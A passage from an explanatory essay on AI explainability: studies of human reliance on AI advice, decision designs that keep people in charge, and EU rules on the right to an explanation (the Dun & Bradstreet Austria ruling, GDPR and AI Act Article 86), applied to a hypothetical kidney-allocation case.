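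In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without the system (55.5%), because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake of relying on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 of them assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, and spent less time and effort on the task.

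These studies show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't yet show that explanations help. Buijsman admits that the usual kinds, including counterfactuals and lists of important features, have made little or no difference to how well people rely on a system. He points out that they also don't help people predict what the system will do, so they may be poor explanations. In a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easy to check did reduce overreliance. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results, the argument from outcomes favors using it.

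He proposes giving AI a different job. One system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and tests to narrow them down, and the doctor then decides using tests she understands. A health insurer automatically pays claims that its system scores highly, and sends the rest to an employee who judges them without the system's help. In both cases a person can explain the decision that matters without mentioning the AI.

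The insurer's method won't work for a single kidney, because approving one patient means refusing the other. The sepsis method might work, because the model could identify a new heart scan as the test that would do most to settle how many years Patient B would gain, and the doctors could then compare the patients themselves. They could give him their own reasons, but their judgment would have all the human weaknesses that made the model attractive.

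### The right to an explanation in European law

European courts have had to decide what counts as an explanation in a much smaller matter. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information she received was unhelpful and apparently wrong, since it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

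In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

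So handing over the algorithm does not count as explaining, and neither would giving Patient B the circuit diagram. The ruling comes close to several of the conditions above. The phrase "actually applied" requires faithfulness, and the Court ties intelligibility to people's ability to give their view and contest the decision. It recommends counterfactuals but does not require them. It also does not require an account of what a system treated as counting in favor of anything, which is hardly necessary for a credit score.

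An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the formula, the value of each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after. That much detail would be more useful to an auditor than to a customer. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The hospital would face this problem immediately, because it can't tell Patient B why Patient A was chosen over him without revealing something about Patient A's health.

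This right applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it might not cover decisions at a hospital where doctors make the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that it covers decisions people make on the basis of an AI system's output, and that the organization using the system has the duty to explain. Article 86 is also narrower, because it covers only certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

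The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. Article 86 is not one of the exceptions, so it has formally applied since that day. But under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, as do the rules that make developers tell users how their systems work. It is therefore doubtful whether Patient B could rely on Article 86 before then.

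Once he can, the hospital will owe him a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It could arguably comply by telling him that a model compared the two patients, that a doctor reviewed the result, and that expected years of life were decisive. If the doctor had adopted that reason, this would accurately describe *her* decision, even if the model's output had depended only on the word "young".
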